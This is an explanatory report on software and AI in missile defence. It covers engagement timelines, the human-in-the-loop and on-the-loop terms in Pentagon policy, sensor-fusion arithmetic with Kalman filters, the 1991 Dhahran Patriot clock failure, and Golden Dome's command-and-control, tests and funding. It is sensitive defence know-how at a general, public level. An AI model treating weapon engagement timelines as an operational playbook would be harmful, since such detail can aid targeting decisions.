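# AI in missile defence: sensor fusion, decision support and human control of firing

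## What missile defence does and how little time it has

Missile defence means finding a missile or armed drone in flight and destroying it before it reaches its target. A defence consists of sensors (mostly radars and infrared satellites), interceptors (usually rockets that explode near the incoming weapon or collide with it), and command and control (the people, software and communications that turn sensor data into orders to fire or hold fire). Armed forces use it to protect ships, bases and cities from conventional weapons. The United States also keeps a small system meant to stop nuclear-armed missiles from North Korea. All of these defences rely heavily on software because the time available ranges from a few seconds to about half an hour.

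### Threats, flight phases and layers

A ballistic missile fires its engines for at most the first few minutes and then coasts along an arc. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range above 5,500 km. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and engineers, divides the flight of an ICBM from North Korea to the continental United States as follows.

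| Phase | What happens | Duration | US defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | The engines burn and the missile climbs on a bright exhaust plume | 3–5 minutes | None exists |
| Midcourse | The warhead coasts through space with the spent final stage and any decoys | 20–30 minutes | Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), with interceptors in Alaska and California; the ship-based Aegis system is a proposed addition |
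| Terminal | The warhead re-enters the atmosphere at about 100 km altitude | Under 1 minute | THAAD, a transportable Army system built for shorter-range missiles, is a proposed addition |

Shorter-range missiles leave less time. The US Missile Defense Agency's archived page *A System of Elements*, which covers ballistic missiles of every range, gives the window for a boost-phase intercept as one to five minutes. By textbook ballistics, a missile with a range of 100 km has a top speed of about 1 km/s and flies for roughly two and a half minutes.

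Cruise missiles resemble small pilotless jets, staying in the atmosphere and able to steer throughout their flight. They are slower than ballistic missiles, according to the Arms Control Association, but do not always give more warning. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says they can fly a few metres above the ground, where the curve of the Earth hides them until they are close. By the standard radar-horizon formula, a radar 20 m above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at 5 m until it is about 28 km away. At 250 m/s, the missile covers that distance in under two minutes.

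Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, so they do not follow a predictable arc. Some are gliders that a rocket lifts and releases, and others are cruise missiles with engines suited to that speed. Armed drones can be much slower. A propeller-driven drone at 180 km/h needs more than three minutes to cover 10 km, but drones strain the defence because many arrive together and they are small and hard to detect. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* points out that the presidential order behind Golden Dome, a planned shield for the whole United States, does not specifically mention drones.

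No single weapon covers all these cases, so defences come in layers. The U.S. Department of Defense's *The Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018) describes the aim as having several chances to shoot, spread over the boost, midcourse and terminal phases. If two independent shots each work half the time, only a quarter of missiles get through. But the American Physical Society panel warns that extra shots add nothing if they fail for the same reason, such as a design flaw or an inability to tell the warhead from other objects. The Atlantic Council brief, which argues for building more defences, calls current US homeland defences effective against the threats they were designed for, while the American Physical Society panel concludes that no system so far has proved effective against realistic ICBM threats.

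### The engagement sequence

Every layer of missile defence follows much the same steps to deal with a threat: detect, track, identify, evaluate, assign, fire, and assess whether it was destroyed. US military doctrine describes the same work with a slightly different list: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

Detection means deciding whether a signal comes from a real object or from noise, weather or a flock of birds. A more sensitive setting gives earlier warning but more false alarms. For a North Korean ICBM, infrared satellites and forward radars would give warning within about a minute of launch. Software then tracks the object by grouping the successive measurements that belong together and using them to continually update an estimate of its position, speed and identity. It also uses this estimate to predict where the object is going.

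Identification means deciding what the object is and whose it is. With aircraft, this may involve identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange that shows an aircraft is friendly. With ballistic missiles, the harder task is discrimination, which means telling a warhead from decoys, debris and spent rocket parts. Threat evaluation then ranks the tracks by danger and urgency, so a rocket heading for open ground ranks below one heading for a hospital.

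Weapon-target assignment is the decision about which interceptors to fire at which threats, how many and when. The American Physical Society panel describes a concept in which GMD would fire four or five interceptors at each object that it cannot rule out as a warhead. Firing requires engagement authority, the right to order or permit it. A named person either holds this authority at that moment or has delegated it in advance. After firing, the defender assesses whether the interceptor destroyed the right object and whether there is time to shoot again. One experimental US system for this assessment uses 22 sensor packages on commercial satellites to record the flash of an impact. It might distinguish the destruction of a heavy warhead from that of a balloon, but the panel doubts that it could tell a warhead from a piece of the booster.

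The steps overlap. A GMD interceptor leaves its silo before the last attempt to pick out the warhead. The kill vehicle, which separates from the rocket and steers into the target, has infrared sensors that first register the approaching objects about a minute before impact, as points of light. They cannot resolve the objects until the last few seconds. Whoever authorises the launch therefore does so before identification is finished. Early errors can also affect later steps. If software labels an airliner as hostile, the system may rank it, assign an interceptor to it and fire, even if every later step works as designed.

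### Four things that people call AI

In missile defence, "AI" refers to at least four kinds of software, which differ in how long they have been in service and how they fail.

Fixed rules are instructions that engineers write in advance, such as marking an object as a threat if it approaches faster than a set speed on a course that passes within a set distance of the ship. Such rules are old, and they are enough for a weapon to act without a person. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Israeli Harpy, an attack drone that could find and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s. The GMD kill vehicle also seems to rely mostly on fixed rules, since its computer compares infrared sensor data with stored information about how a warhead should look. An inspector can read and check a rule, but the rule may fail in a situation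 its writer did not foresee.

Mathematical optimisation calculates the best available choice for a stated goal within a set of limits. For example, it can assign twelve interceptors to eight missiles in the way that minimises the expected damage. Operations researchers have worked on that problem since the 1950s. The standard tracking methods, which weigh each new measurement against a prediction to keep the expected error small, date from around 1960 and have also been in service for decades. Even a flawless optimiser can give a bad answer if its inputs or goal are wrong, because it takes both as given.

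Machine learning derives its rule from examples. Its obvious uses in missile defence are classifying tracks and distinguishing warheads from decoys, but the public record on these uses is thin. The American Physical Society panel says that machine learning, with better sensors, might speed up the estimate of a missile's path and the decision to fire, but nobody has yet quantified by how much. The panel also expects a defence to have little detailed prior information about an enemy's decoys, so a program may have few real examples to learn from. Simulation can supply examples, but then the program learns the simulator's assumptions. Outside missile defence, the technology is already used in combat. Just Security describes the Ukrainian quadcopters that struck Russian airfields in June 2025 as able to prioritise targets by onboard computer vision and to keep operating after losing contact with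 the pilot.

Language models are the newest kind of AI in this field. They are trained on text and can summarise, answer questions and propose plans. Scale AI, which sells this technology, promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which such systems would combine incoming data, offer commanders courses of action and carry out multi-step tasks. These uses concern the planning and staff work around an engagement more than the seconds in which a battery fires.

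The distinction matters when someone reports that "AI" speeds up missile defence. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) attribute their expected time savings to "expert systems and AI" together. Expert systems follow fixed rules. A buyer needs to find out which kind of software is on offer before deciding what evidence to ask for.

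### Where the person stands

Any of the four can advise a person or act alone. Three phrases describe the person's role in firing. With a human in the loop, the system fires only after a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it selects a target and fires with no person able to intervene.

The Pentagon's terms do not correspond exactly to "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the Pentagon's official definition of an autonomous weapon system covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The definition expressly includes systems that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon with a human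 on the loop counts as autonomous. The category nearest to a human in the loop is "semi-autonomous", but it is looser, because it lets an operator select a specific group of targets and leave the individual engagements to the weapon.

The same equipment can also change category. Just Security cites the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, markets with an operator "on the loop", although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. An evaluator needs to know both what a system can do and what its owner lets it do.

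Even officials confuse the terms for human control. In the NOTUS news article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls that requirement a myth. The text of the directive, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), supports Horowitz. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it does not require its special senior review for supervised automatic fire in local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

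### A time budget

How much a person can contribute depends on the time between detecting a missile and the last moment an interceptor can be launched to stop it. Suppose a missile flies straight at a base at 1 km/s and a radar detects it 40 km away. The defence must hit it at least 5 km from the base, with an interceptor that also averages 1 km/s.

The missile takes 35 seconds to fly from 40 km to 5 km. The interceptor needs the last 5 of those seconds to reach the meeting point, so it must leave when the missile is at 10 km, 30 seconds after detection. If building a reliable track takes 10 seconds, 20 remain in which to identify the object, evaluate it, assign an interceptor and authorise the shot. In general:

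decision time = (D − d) / v − d / u − s

where D is the detection distance, d the distance of the intercept, v the missile's speed, u the interceptor's average speed and s the time spent on tracking.

That 20 seconds depends heavily on the missile's speed and the radar's detection range. If the missile flies at 2 km/s, 2.5 seconds remain, because tracking and the interceptor's flight take as long as before. If the radar detects the missile at 20 km instead of 40, no time remains. Allowing for a second shot also reduces the time to decide. Suppose the crew needs 3 seconds to see whether the first shot worked before firing again at the last moment. The first intercept must then happen at 13 km, so its interceptor must launch when the missile is at 26 km, which leaves 4 seconds for the first decision. Software can help without taking part in the decision. For example, cutting the tracking time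 from 10 seconds to 5 gives the crew 5 more seconds to decide.

In twenty seconds, a trained operator can probably check a clear recommendation and approve it, but cannot investigate a doubtful track or consult a superior. With only 2.5 seconds, a supervisor on the loop has too little time to use their veto.

In midcourse, an ICBM coasts for 20 to 30 minutes, which gives people time to compare sensor data and consult before they commit an interceptor. In the final minute, however, the kill vehicle's computer selects the target.

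Time is also short in the boost phase, and the distances are much greater. The American Physical Society panel modelled two North Korean missiles. For the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, a defence could calculate where to aim about 65 seconds after launch, some 20 seconds after first detecting the missile. It would have to hit the missile by about 260 seconds after launch to protect the whole continental United States. For the faster-burning, solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, the corresponding times are 45 and 145 seconds. Interceptors launched as soon as the defence knows where to aim would therefore have about 195 seconds to reach the Hwasong-15 and 100 seconds to reach the Hwasong-18, while the missile accelerates away from them.

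The panel calls any delay beyond that point "decision time", which could be used to check whether the object is an ICBM, some other missile or a deliberate deception. Against the Hwasong-15, 30 seconds of decision time would cut about 120 km from the radius within which a fast (5 km/s) interceptor could be based. Against a Hwasong-18 launched towards Boston from north-central North Korea, the panel found no usable sea or air base for such an interceptor even with zero decision time, so removing the human from the firing decision would not make that defence workable.

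Jones and colleagues studied the same time pressure by simulating single threats that left 58.65, 9.72 or 1.51 minutes to respond. They counted 17 decision points in the engagement sequence. Unaided people always finished in time when they had 58.65 minutes. With 9.72 minutes available, a mixture of human and automated decisions took 8.08 minutes on average. The shortest case allowed about 5 seconds per decision, and the defence succeeded only when software made every decision and cut the time taken by more than 97 per cent. However, the team had assumed how much time each level of automation would save, and the simulation did not test whether the faster decisions would have been right.

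## Combining sensor data across a defence network

The time left for a decision depends on how early a defence has a reliable track, and a single sensor can rarely provide one for a missile's whole flight. An infrared satellite detects the launch plume, but by itself it measures only direction, not distance. A radar measures distance more accurately than bearing, and it can't detect low-flying objects below its horizon. Yet every stage of an intercept needs sensor data, as CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control* notes. Data fusion combines measurements from many sensors into one set of tracks, so that ideally each object appears once, with a single position, speed and identity.

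### From measurements to tracks

Fusion software repeats four steps as new data arrive. The first is to put every measurement on the same clock and the same map, since each radar measures distance, bearing and elevation from its own position and at its own time. If two radars' clocks differ by a tenth of a second, a missile flying at 2 km/s appears in two places 200 m apart. If a radar's alignment is off by a tenth of a degree, it misplaces an object 200 km away by about 350 m. Such errors push every measurement the same way, so taking more measurements does not average them out. Engineers correct them by pointing several sensors at an object at a known position, such as a satellite, and adjusting each sensor until their measurements match.

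The software then matches measurements to tracks. For each existing track, it predicts where the object should be now and sets a region around that prediction, called a gate. A measurement inside the gate may belong to the track, and one outside every gate may start a new track. A wide gate lets in noise and neighbouring objects, while a narrow one misses an object that turns. When several objects fly close together, simple programs give each track the nearest measurement. Better ones search for the set of pairings with the smallest total mismatch, or keep several possible pairings for a few seconds and use later measurements to choose between them.

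The third step updates the estimate, usually with a Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter carries the old estimate forward at the object's estimated speed and increases its stated error, because the object may have turned or accelerated in the meantime. It then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

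P is the variance (the square of the standard error) of the prediction, and R is the variance of the measurement. If the prediction is poor and the sensor is precise, K is close to 1 and the filter mostly follows the sensor. If the sensor is noisy, K is close to 0 and the measurement hardly moves the track. A real filter does the same for position and velocity in three dimensions, using matrices instead of single numbers.

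Finally, the software merges tracks from different sensors. Many sensors send finished tracks instead of raw measurements because tracks use less radio bandwidth. The receiving computer must work out which tracks describe the same object before combining them.

### Two sensors, one object

Suppose sensor A detects an object at a distance of 40.0 km, with a standard error of 0.2 km, and sensor B detects one at 40.6 km, with a standard error of 0.4 km. The reports differ by 0.6 km, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.2² + 0.4²), or 0.45 km, so they are 1.3 standard errors apart. If both sensors were tracking the same object, measurement error would produce a gap at least this large almost one time in five, so the two reports may well describe the same object.

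The best way to combine them is to weight each report by the inverse of its variance. A gets a weight of 1/0.2² = 25 and B a weight of 1/0.4² = 6.25:

combined position = (25 × 40.0 + 6.25 × 40.6) / 31.25 = 40.12 km

combined standard error = 1 / √31.25 = 0.18 km

The Kalman formula gives the same answer if A's report is the prediction and B's is the measurement, because the gain K is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 0.2.

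The combined error depends only on the sensors' stated errors, not on whether their readings agree, so averaging cannot correct a mistake in matching those readings to the same object. If B had reported 42.0 km, 4.5 standard errors from A, the same arithmetic would have put the object at 40.4 km, where neither sensor detected anything, and would still have given an error of 0.18 km.

The arithmetic also assumes that the two reports are independent. If A's report reaches the command post by two routes and the software counts it as coming from two sensors, the position stays at 40.0 km but the stated error falls from 0.20 km to 1/√50 = 0.14 km, even though the second copy adds no information. With four copies, the stated error would fall to 0.10 km.

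This can happen without anyone sending the same message twice. A's command post sends its track to B's post, which combines the two reports and returns the result, 40.12 km with an error of 0.18. If A's post treats the returned track as a report from an independent sensor and combines it with its own, it calculates 40.07 km with an error of 0.13. The estimate has moved back towards A's original estimate, and the stated error is smaller than the data from the two sensors justify and shrinks further with each exchange.

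Designers can break the loop by attaching the source to every report, so that a computer can recognise its own data, or by sending raw measurements and letting each post build its own tracks. A more cautious method, covariance intersection, combines tracks without assuming that they are independent. In the one-dimensional example, it would keep A's estimate and its error of 0.2 km and gain nothing from B's report. The method helps more when the sensors are precise in different directions, as when two radars observe an object from the side and from the front.

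### How fusion errors appear

Duplicate tracks are the easiest error to notice. One aircraft appears as two symbols flying side by side, typically because of an uncorrected misalignment between two sensors. A crew may think the raid is larger than it is and fire two interceptors at one target. The duplicate may also lack the original track's "friendly" label. Software can also create duplicates when it underestimates its own error. If it calculates an error of 0.14 km when the true figure is 0.20 km, it sets too narrow a gate, rejects a genuine measurement and starts a second track with it.

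When two objects pass close to each other, the software can assign each object's measurements to the other's track, which swaps their labels. A friendly aircraft may then be labelled "hostile" and a threat "friendly". The operator sees nothing odd because both symbols continue smoothly across the screen. A new IFF reply or another check of the radar signature can reveal the swap if the software allows new evidence to overturn an old label.

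Stale data are hard to see because many systems keep moving an object's symbol along its last known course after measurements stop arriving. This is reasonable for a second or two, but an object turning at 5 g (about 50 m/s²) is 400 m from its straight-line prediction after four seconds. The display needs to show the age of the last measurement and increase the stated error as that measurement ages.

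A filter can understate its errors without any visible sign on the screen, but engineers can detect this in recorded data by comparing each new measurement with the filter's prediction for it. If the stated errors are accurate and follow a normal distribution, about one measurement in twenty will fall more than two standard errors from its prediction. If one in five does, the stated errors are too small. An evaluator can ask for this count without access to the source code.

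### The clock at Dhahran

The best-documented tracking failure in missile defence involved only one radar and came from a single faulty time calculation. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A battery of Patriot, the Army's mobile air defence system, was protecting the air base there but did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the software in the battery's weapons control computer.

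Patriot's designers built it to shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and they expected it to run for only a few hours in one place. After the radar first detected an object, the computer used the time to calculate a range gate, the region where the object should appear next if it was a Scud. The system counted time in tenths of a second as a whole number, then converted the count into a number with a fractional part. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. According to GAO's figures, the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second for each tenth of a second counted, so the loss grew for as long as the system stayed on.

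| Hours of continuous operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The gate shifts by the clock error multiplied by a speed of about 2 km/s. After about 20 hours, the shift is 137 m, which puts the target outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had run for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times as far. The battery searched the wrong part of the sky, could not track the Scud and did not engage it.

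Two weeks earlier, on 11 February, the Army had received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Project officials said the system would lose a Scud at a shift of 50 per cent, which it would reach after 20 hours because the shift grows in proportion to time. The officials did not calculate that limit, because they assumed that no other user ran the system for eight hours or more at a time. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they told users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but did not say how long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

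Restarting the computer would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Better records might also have exposed the problem sooner. US commanders had portable data recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis used theirs and found the shift. After Dhahran, anyone judging a newer system has reason to ask for a test that runs longer than any crew is likely to leave the equipment on, and for recordings from operational use. Both matter even more for a network, which has more clocks and more conversions between them.

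### What learned methods can add

The Kalman filter gives the best estimate when the object moves according to known linear equations and the sensor errors are random, bell-shaped and of known size. A manoeuvring missile violates the first condition. In the example above, K was 0.2, so a measurement 0.6 km from the prediction moved the estimate by only 0.12 km. If the object had turned, most of the error would remain. A filter with K set to 0.8 would follow the turn more closely, but it would also follow more of the noise in each measurement. Engineers have long dealt with this by running several filters side by side, one for straight flight and others for different kinds of turn, and favouring whichever has recently predicted best.

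Machine learning can replace parts of this chain. In one design, a neural network chooses K from the pattern of recent prediction errors, and the rest of the filter is unchanged. Other networks learn to match measurements to tracks by the shape of the radar echo as well as by position, which could prevent some swapped identities. How much machine learning could help depends on the threat. A hypersonic glider's manoeuvres are hard to specify in advance, so a program that learns from examples could improve the predictions. A warhead coasting through space follows a path determined almost completely by gravity, so the existing equations predict it well and the remaining difficulty is discrimination.

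A learned tracker may output a position without a reliable estimate of its error, which the other steps need to set gates and weights. If it was trained on simulated turns, it may also fail on a turn that the simulator never produced, while still reporting a small error. A fair comparison would test it against a well-tuned set of classical filters, since a single filter that assumes straight flight is a weak baseline. Both would run on the same recorded flights, including types of flight absent from the training data. The comparison would cover average position error, the number of identity swaps and whether the stated errors are accurate.

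### One centre or many

A network can combine sensor data in one place or in many. In a central design, every sensor sends its measurements to one computer, which builds the tracks and tells each battery what to engage. When the links work, this gives the most accurate picture, because the computer has all the raw data and can count each measurement once. A central design also makes it easier to stop two batteries from firing at the same missile. But it needs fast, reliable links, and an attack on the centre could affect every battery.

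In a distributed design, each command post builds its own picture and shares it with the others, so the rest can keep working if one is lost. However, double counting and conflicting pictures are more likely, which can lead two batteries to fire at the same missile or each to leave it to the other.

When links fail in a central design, batteries either stop or fall back on their own radars, depending on how the system was designed. In a distributed design, they keep operating with the sensors they can still reach, but their pictures of the airspace increasingly differ. Reconnecting them is also risky, because the software must merge two sets of tracks, some of them old, without duplicating objects or restoring labels that one side has already corrected.

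A defence can fail after losing a data link even if all its software still works. In the earlier example of a missile approaching a base at 1 km/s, the crew had 20 seconds to decide if the missile was detected at 40 km, and no time if it was detected at 20 km. If the 40 km track comes from a remote radar and the battery's own radar reaches only 20 km, the crew loses all 20 seconds when the link fails.

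US forces already use networks of both kinds. The Missile Defense Agency's C2BMC (Command and Control, Battle Management, and Communications) connects satellites and widely separated radars with the GMD, Aegis, THAAD and Patriot weapon systems. It combines tracks and sends them to the weapon systems, each of which keeps its own fire-control computer. In a test in April 2011, a radar on Wake Island tracked a target and C2BMC relayed the track to a destroyer, which launched its interceptor before its own radar had found the target. The Navy calls this "launch on remote". In December 2018, an Aegis site in Hawaii completed an intercept using data from remote sensors, which is known as "engage on remote". Engage on remote lets an interceptor engage targets beyond the range of the shooter's radar, but the shot depends on the link until much later in the engagement than in launch on remote.

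The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) works at the battery level, connecting radars, launchers and command posts over a shared fire-control network. A launcher can use a track from another unit's radar, and one command post can take over from another. A traditional Patriot battery relies on its own radar, so losing that radar disables its launchers. In a flight test in July 2021, IBCS combined data from Army and Marine Corps radars and F-35 aircraft while one target jammed the radars, and a Patriot interceptor hit a second target. Poland was the first foreign country to buy the system.

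Ukraine has built a network of thousands of microphones on poles that pick up the sound of propeller-driven drones. Each sensor is cheap and imprecise, and losing a few matters little. Sound takes about ten seconds to travel 3.4 km, and a drone flying at 180 km/h covers 500 m in that time. The software must therefore correct each microphone's report for the sound's travel time before combining the reports.

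### Golden Dome as a fusion project

Golden Dome raises the same problems on a continental scale. Liang (2026) reports in *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* that General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force, who directs the programme, described two stages in September 2026. The first, due by 2028, is to integrate existing capabilities against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes on national leaders. That stage is therefore largely a matter of data fusion and command and control. The second, due by 2035, would add newer technologies such as lasers and other directed-energy weapons.

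General Gregory Guillot of US Northern Command, who would operate Golden Dome, told Congress in March 2026 that he wants to connect "probably a dozen or more" separate command-and-control systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*. Operators would then follow a threat on one screen from boost to terminal phase and bring in any suitable sensor or weapon. Guetlein calls the software that would connect the systems a "glue layer".

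Guetlein acknowledges in *Advancing the Golden Dome Shield*, an article from AFCEA, a US association for military communications, that the individual systems were never meant to work together. His office directly runs only the command-and-control work. The Navy and the Missile Defense Agency build radars, the Army builds interceptors alongside them, and the Space Force develops interceptors to be stationed in orbit. Each organisation has its own clocks, coordinates, message formats and ways of labelling tracks. John Carbone of Everfox, a company that sells secure data-transfer products, says in the same article that the sensors also operate at different levels of secrecy, which makes combining their data harder. If a track's source is removed under secrecy rules before the track reaches the fusion software, the double counting described above becomes harder to prevent.

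Guetlein (2026), in *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*, told senators that all components of the system "can operate independently" and that the Pentagon can replace any of them without rebuilding the whole. This suggests a distributed design in which components also share a common picture. He did not explain how much capability each component would keep without the network, which matters most to a battery that relies on another unit's radar. This may soon matter outside the United States too, because Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* says that the system could migrate to US forces overseas.

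Nine companies are building the command-and-control layer. Six formed a consortium in 2025, and the Pentagon later added Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon (part of RTX). Thomas (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal* and Reuters, names five of the original six: Anduril, Palantir, Aalyria, Swoop and Scale AI, which promotes "agentic warfare". Each firm has its own contract, but together they decide who builds which part and show Guetlein their progress every week. With his chief engineer's approval, they can vote out a member that fails to deliver, but they had not removed anyone by March 2026. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Guetlein said the government owns the "technical baseline" and acts as lead integrator.

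This arrangement lets the Pentagon change one supplier without starting again, and weekly demonstrations should reveal a broken interface early. But fusion errors often arise between components that each work as specified. One firm's software may send a track with a correctly stated error, and another's may wrongly treat that track as independent of its other data. All nine firms need common rules for time, coordinates, sources and stated errors, and the government, as lead integrator, has taken responsibility for them.

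### The tests so far

By March 2026 the consortium had held a live demonstration, after which Guetlein called the new network "comparable" to older Missile Defense Agency and Army systems. That would be quick progress for a group about six months old, but "comparable" does not mean that the new software tracks better than the systems it is meant to connect.

Guetlein has also described two larger tests. The first took place in autumn 2025. Defense Daily's *Guetlein* (2026) reports him as saying that it hit its target and showed that the programme's approach to command and control was right. The second took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June 2026. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth said that the system "autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" many incoming drones and cruise missiles. Guetlein said that the test put more threats in the air than any earlier test at White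 Sands and met every objective he had set.

His deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, says in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) that the tests were designed to validate software and new "sensor-to-shooter linkages" over longer distances than before. A sensor-to-shooter link carries a track from the sensor to the weapon that will use it, as C2BMC did for the destroyer in 2011. A successful shot over such a link shows that the track arrived in time and was accurate enough for that interceptor.

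The public accounts offer little else for outsiders to judge the fusion by. They give no figures for targets, position errors, delays, duplicate tracks or swapped identities, and they do not describe what happened when a link failed, if the testers tried one. A test against drones and cruise missiles also does not show how the software would handle a warhead among decoys in space. Guetlein called the June test a fraction of what the programme must do by 2028, and he plans a more complex one in 2027. In November his civilian deputy, Marcia Holmes, said that the command-and-control system had passed multiple tests "with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that specifics were still hard to obtain.

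An announced pass may reveal little, as a related competition shows. In August Guetlein said that 12 contractors developing space-based interceptors had passed their first ground tests, Liang reports. Yet the Pentagon later dropped SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems from the part of the competition covering software to control those interceptors. The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО* cites unnamed sources who told Bloomberg that the three companies' results in that first stage had been too weak. SpaceX still works on other Golden Dome software.

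### Cost and funding

Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion through 2035, up from an original $175 billion because the Pentagon chose to speed up some space systems. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion in 2026 dollars, including 20 years of operation.

The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems. Just over $1 trillion of CBO's total is for acquisition, and about 70 per cent of that would pay for interceptors in space. TWZ's *Golden Dome Missile Defense Shield At Risk Of Grinding To A Halt* (2026) reports that CBO assumed 7,800 of them in orbit at any one time. Most of the dispute is therefore about the number of interceptors in orbit. Guetlein says such estimates do not describe what he is building, but outsiders cannot check his claim because the Pentagon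 has not published its design and has refused CBO's requests for briefings. There is also no official public price for the command-and-control software that is to connect everything, and Guetlein has declined to disclose one.

Golden Dome's more immediate problem is funding for 2027. Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion by April 2026, most of it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by simple majority. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion through reconciliation and only $398 million in the regular budget. In August, Guetlein warned that without the reconciliation money "there is no Golden Dome". A continuing resolution, the usual stopgap, would provide little because it funds programmes at the level of their previous regular budget, and Golden Dome's was close to zero.

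Senate appropriators responded in November with a bill that would provide about $9.4 billion through the regular budget. The bill also contains two items that matter directly to fusion: $170 million for missile defence software and integration, and $3.3 billion for the Space Force's data network, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Smith (2026) reports in *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* that on 23 November the White House asked Congress to include $5 billion for Golden Dome in the next stopgap measure.

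Holmes said in November that the stopgap did not worry her, because the programme had already committed all its 2026 money to contracts. Those contracts keep current work going, but further tests depend on 2027 funding, as DefenseScoop reported in August. At the start of December, IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported that Congress had passed none of its 12 annual spending bills and had not agreed on a replacement for the stopgap expiring on 11 December.

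## Detecting and identifying incoming threats

A fused track gives an object's position and speed. Before acting on it, a crew also needs to know whether the track comes from a real object, what kind of object it is and whether it is hostile. Radar, infrared sensors and IFF each help with some of these questions more than others.

### Is something there?

A radar transmits pulses and measures the energy that returns from each small region of sky. Receiver noise, rain, waves and birds also produce readings, so the software reports a detection only when a reading exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of real targets the software reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other readings it reports as targets.

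Suppose noise alone produces readings on a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and a missile's echo moves the centre to 3. The threshold for declaring a detection then determines both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 0.13% |

Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but makes a radar miss more real objects. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.13 per cent is far too high for a search radar, because one that checks a million readings per scan would report about 1,350 objects that do not exist. Radars therefore use higher thresholds and need stronger echoes, which is one reason they detect small drones late.

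Reducing both errors takes more evidence. If the software keeps the threshold at 2 but reports an object only when at least two of three scans exceed it, the detection rate rises from 84 to 93 per cent and the false-alarm rate falls from 2.3 to 0.15 per cent. This assumes that the errors in one scan are unrelated to those in the next, which is reasonable for receiver noise but wrong for a flock of birds. At two seconds each, the two extra scans take four seconds, and the crew in the earlier example of a missile approaching a base had only 20 seconds to decide.

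### What kind of object is it?

An object's speed rules out many possibilities, since no aircraft in service flies at 2 km/s. For slower objects, radar can also detect spinning propellers and jet-engine blades, which shift the frequency of part of the echo in a regular pattern. This helps to distinguish a drone from a bird of similar size. The strength of the echo is less reliable because it varies greatly with the angle at which the radar beam hits the object.

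A radar can also measure length if it transmits over a wide band of frequencies. The smallest difference in distance it can resolve is the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth, which is 15 m for a bandwidth of 10 MHz and 15 cm for 1 GHz. A warhead about a metre long appears as a single point at 10 MHz and as a row of six or seven points at 1 GHz. Resolution across the line of sight is much coarser. A radar with a 20 m antenna and a 3 cm wavelength has a beam about 1.5 km wide at a distance of 1,000 km. Software must therefore infer an object's shape from its length and how its echo varies as it turns.

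Infrared sensors measure heat. While a missile's engines burn, the brightness and duration of the plume help to identify the type of missile, but Wright (2026) points out in *Space-based Missile Defense* that the plume gives only an approximate position for the missile's body. After the engines stop, the target is dim, and an interceptor needs a sensor for longer infrared wavelengths. The sensor on the GMD kill vehicle has an aperture of 20 cm and weighs an estimated 15 kg. From far away, it can measure little more than an object's brightness and how that changes as the object tumbles.

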